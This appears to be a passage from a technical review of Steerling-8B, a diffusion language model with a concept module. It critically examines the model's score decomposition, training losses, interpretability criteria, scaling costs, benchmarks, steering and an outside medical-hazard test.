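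h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the 33,732 supervised concepts. Each has a value kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h, and a vector Kᵢ, which stays the same in every text. The second sum has the same form and covers 101,196 unsupervised concepts, which have no labels. To save memory, the developers built all the unsupervised concepts' vectors from the same 256 directions. The residual ε is what remains after the two sums. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest supervised concepts and the 128 strongest unsupervised ones contribute to the sums at each position.

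People can name the unsupervised concepts only after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typographic errors and broken Unicode characters. A list of concepts drawn from document topics could easily miss these.

Because the output layer is a weighted sum, the score of a token y splits exactly. If W_y holds that token's output weights, then

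score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (3, 1), and the model is choosing between "ballot", with output weights (1, 0), and "match", with (0, 1). The supervised concept "elections" has the vector (2, 0) and the value 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). An unsupervised concept contributes (0, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (1.2, 0.5).

| Part | "ballot" | "match" |
|---|---|---|
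| "Elections" | 1.8 | 0 |
| Unsupervised concept | 0 | 0.5 |
| Residual | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Total with "elections" set to 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Suppressing "elections" lowers the score for "ballot" by exactly 1.8. If the model were choosing between "ballot" and only one other token, the probability of "ballot" would fall from 88% to 55%. "Ballot" would still be more likely because the residual also raises its score.

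### What the exact sum leaves open

The split would be exact for any set of concept vectors, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. Unless someone edits a value, the three parts add up to h, and the output layer receives the same input as it would without the module. If all the concept vectors in the finished model were replaced with random ones, the model would write the same text, and the breakdown of every score would be just as exact. An edit only has an effect if the residual keeps its old value rather than being recomputed.

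The output layer of an ordinary language model also computes a weighted sum, so researchers could split its scores in the same way, into contributions from directions found by probes or a sparse autoencoder, plus a residual. Steerling-8B adds training that encourages the units to match their names and the residual to stay small.

In a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that training activations to match labels could make the model seem interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Editing the module certainly changes the scores, but we can't tell from the equation how much the model relies on the concepts when nobody edits them.

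The account also begins at h, so it doesn't explain why the 32 layers below gave "elections" a value of 0.9. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Since the concept's vector and the output weights are fixed, "elections" favours the same words in the same proportions in every text. It can explain why the model is writing about an election, but hardly why it names different winners in different articles. That difference has to come from the other concepts or the residual.

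### Four loss terms

Training minimises the sum of four terms, all with a weight of 1:

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | average of −log(probability of the correct token) over masked positions | good predictions |
| Concept loss | average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over concepts and chunks | units that match their labels |
| Reconstruction | average of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖² | a small residual |
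| Independence | ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(N − 1)) | less overlap between supervised and unsupervised concepts |

In the concept loss, y is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk. In the reconstruction term, û is the sum of the unsupervised contributions, and k̂* is what the supervised concepts would contribute if their values matched the labels. In the independence term, Φ and Ψ hold the supervised and unsupervised contributions at N masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and d is the length of h. This term is zero when the two contributions are uncorrelated, but minimizing it, like whitening, doesn't remove nonlinear relationships. The last two terms train only the unsupervised part of the module.

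The labels describe chunks, while the units have a value at every token. The model therefore combines the values at the masked tokens:

p = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. But a value of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens also gives about 0.78. A unit can therefore reduce this loss by being weakly active at every token, without showing where the concept occurs.

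Training to predict the masked words can also cause leakage. To limit it, the training program replaces the units' values with the labels before it computes the output. It does this every time at first, later half of the time, and not at all by the end, which is a compromise between Koh and colleagues' independent and joint schemes. In a trial with a smaller model, phasing out the replacement early didn't affect accuracy on language tasks. But when Mistral rated how well each concept's favoured words matched its name, the average levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the program kept replacing the values half of the time.

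### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues argue that probes can find information that a model doesn't use. They define a model as inherently interpretable if its training ensures five things:

| Condition | Requirement | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept values are part of the computation that produces the score | Built in, though the values cancel out unless someone edits them |
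| Agreement | The predicted effect of an edit is within a tolerance ξ of the actual effect | Exact for edits inside the module; other edits need tests |
| Validity | The edits resemble situations from training | Depends on the training; needs tests |
| Interpretation | The descriptions accurately describe what the values encode | Needs tests |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a share ζ of the prediction | Needs tests |

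The design alone therefore guarantees two of the conditions, but only for edits inside the module. In the example, the predicted and actual changes for "ballot" are both −1.8, so ξ is zero. This applies to one position at one step. Once an edit changes a word, the transformer reads the new word when it fills in the others, and the equation doesn't predict what happens next.

One reason for choosing a diffusion model is that it allows a valid test of how much an input word matters. People can replace the word with the mask token, which appears constantly in training and which the model has learned to treat as missing information. Ordinary language models usually have no trained equivalent. Editing concept values is likewise a valid test only if the model has been trained on edited values, and Steerling-8B wasn't until late in its training.

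Madsen and colleagues use leakage to show why interpretation is a separate condition. If a "sports" unit also encodes gender, its name is incomplete even if the model can perfectly predict the effect of changing the unit. In their main automatic test, Mistral rates how well the words a concept's vector favours most match the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This tests the unit's effect on the output, but a leaky unit could still get a high rating because the test doesn't examine what activates it.

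### How accurate the units are

The reported concept loss on new text, 0.002, is little evidence that the units detect the right concepts. The small labelling model assigned 4.93 million concept labels to 597,000 test chunks, or about 8 of the 33,732 concepts per chunk. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 0.00024, would have a loss of 0.0023. Almost all concepts are absent from any given chunk, so the average loss is tiny whether or not the units find the few that are present.

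Guide Labs also reports a more useful figure, an AUROC of 96.2% for detecting the supervised concepts with the units. If this also holds within a typical chunk, 3.8% of the absent concepts, or nearly 1,300, would on average score higher than a concept that is present. The AUROC also treats the small model's labels as correct, and those had an average rating of only 2.94.

### How much passes through the concepts

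Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score:

share = (|supervised| + |unsupervised|) / (|supervised| + |unsupervised| + |residual|)

In the example, the share for "ballot" is 1.8 / 3.0, or 60%. For Steerling-8B, the average share was 87.6% and rose to 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

This share combines the named concepts with three times as many unnamed ones, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, the share is 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the score comes entirely from the residual.

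Removing the residual is a more direct test, and the company's two results differ. Guide Labs removed it from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a residual from the start, and it did clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations where guessing gives 25%, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual. The two results may differ because the finished model was trained with a residual that was sometimes dropped to discourage reliance on it, whereas the smaller model had to learn everything without one.

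### The price in ability

To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary language models with and without it, with 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ with it, a factor of 31, although they say the runs cover three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and they report no model of that size without the module.

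In ordinary language models, every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 12.9% without the module and 14.9% with it. In diffusion models, the figures were 11.5% and 15.3%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

The runs show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish that the penalty is fixed either. These percentages describe how fast the loss falls, and a constant difference in that rate matters more as compute increases. Madsen and colleagues expect the faster improvement with the module to be partly an artefact. The concept list is the same for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

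In ordinary language models, adding the module also lowers the fitted estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute from 1.86 to 1.19. This suggests that something is distorted, because a module can't make the text itself more predictable. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap slightly.

The curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. Madsen and colleagues expect the module to take up less than 1% of a frontier model. That assumes the list of concepts stays at its present length, but they hope to expand it to millions.

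They also compared Steerling-8B with other open models of about the same size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the original models and six partly different ones for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Original | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
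| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The original Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of its peers, close to the company's claim of 10%. It scores 23% below OLMo 2, and the instruction-following version scores 26% below the average of its peers. The models also differ in training data, compute and design, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the concept module alone. Most of the peers' scores come from other developers' reports, whose test conditions may differ.

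Steerling-8B solves 44% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics. Current frontier models solve almost all of them and are almost certainly far larger than Steerling-8B.

Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses come from training mistakes unrelated to interpretability. Training masked an increasing share of the text, up to about 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The data also contained little mathematics or code. A further 150 billion tokens of training with lighter masking and better data raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

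But the first run also harmed the concepts. In its final third, the supervised and unsupervised contributions became much more strongly correlated, a problem that had not shown up in smaller trials. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to heavier masking and to replacing the units' values with the labels less often.

The claim that interpretability improves with scale is based on four measures: the concept loss, the independence loss, the share that passes through the concepts, and the match between the concepts' names and the words they favour. All four improved with compute in the smaller models. At Steerling-8B's size, the independence loss was better than expected from the compute curve, while the share and the match were slightly worse.

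### Steering

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the company doesn't simply raise the unit's value. It adds the concept's vector, scaled to length one, to the transformer's activations in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

activations ← activations + γ × K / ‖K‖

The strength γ differs between concepts so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. This edit passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the module, so the exact equation no longer predicts its effect.

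Suppression also lowers the scores of the words that the concept's vector favours. It changes only these scores, because subtracting the concept's full contribution would also raise the scores of words that the vector disfavours. For "academic and commercial publishing", the disfavoured words included "problem" and "breakpoints". The reduction depends on the vector and a chosen strength, not on whether the unit is active, so this part of suppression works like a weighted list of discouraged words.

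In the main test, Mistral rated text for 72 random concepts on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first training run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt, first training run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
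| Steering, first training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but produces much worse text. After the first run, about a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. According to the developers, the model had never encountered such edits, so knowing a concept's location and having a trained vector for it weren't enough to control it.

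They therefore added short phases of steering practice, using about 400 million tokens with labels for individual words. One new loss term, −log k, pushes the unit's value, k, towards 1 wherever the program adds its vector. The other is −log of the total probability the model gives to the concept's high-lift words at those positions, so a combined probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61.

In a separate comparison, the practice raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving the text. It had no clear effect on benchmarks. Further training without the practice had already improved steering. The final model's combined score is still only about equal to the score with a plain prompt before the further training. Guide Labs says that concept control can replace thousands of safety training examples, but these tests don't measure safety.

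### An outside test on medical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing the values of Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 short medical cases, of which doctors had classified 144 as hazardous. The model recognised 51 of the hazardous cases. For each case, the researchers used the other cases to find the 20 concepts most associated with correct detections of that type of hazard, then changed the values of those concepts.

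They compared this with steering in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model without concept units. There, they took the average activations for the hazards that the model had recognised, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added this direction while the model wrote its answer. The Steerling results cover the 132 hazards in the cases that doctors had written for the study:

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
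|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high values from correct detections | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: direction added at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling did more harm than good and was no better than changing random ones. Turning the concepts off also had much the same effect as turning them up, which is hard to explain if the model was using them to recognise hazards.

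This is the most direct outside evidence against the steering claims, but the test was difficult for Steerling. The public model wasn't trained to follow instructions, and its original answers were randomly sampled, so an answer could differ after even a meaningless edit. Basu and colleagues call the concept list medical, but only 8% of the concepts are medical. They also set the units' values directly, whereas the company adds vectors in earlier layers.

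A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers recognised only 45% of the hazards, so it wasn't making good use of information in its activations. Steering Qwen with a direction found after training corrected more mistakes than it caused, though three quarters of the missed hazards remained. Steering with the concept units did not correct more mistakes than it caused. The Qwen steering result is probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the direction on the same cases they used to calculate it. They fitted probes only to Qwen, so the study doesn't compare a probe and a concept unit for the same concept in the same model.
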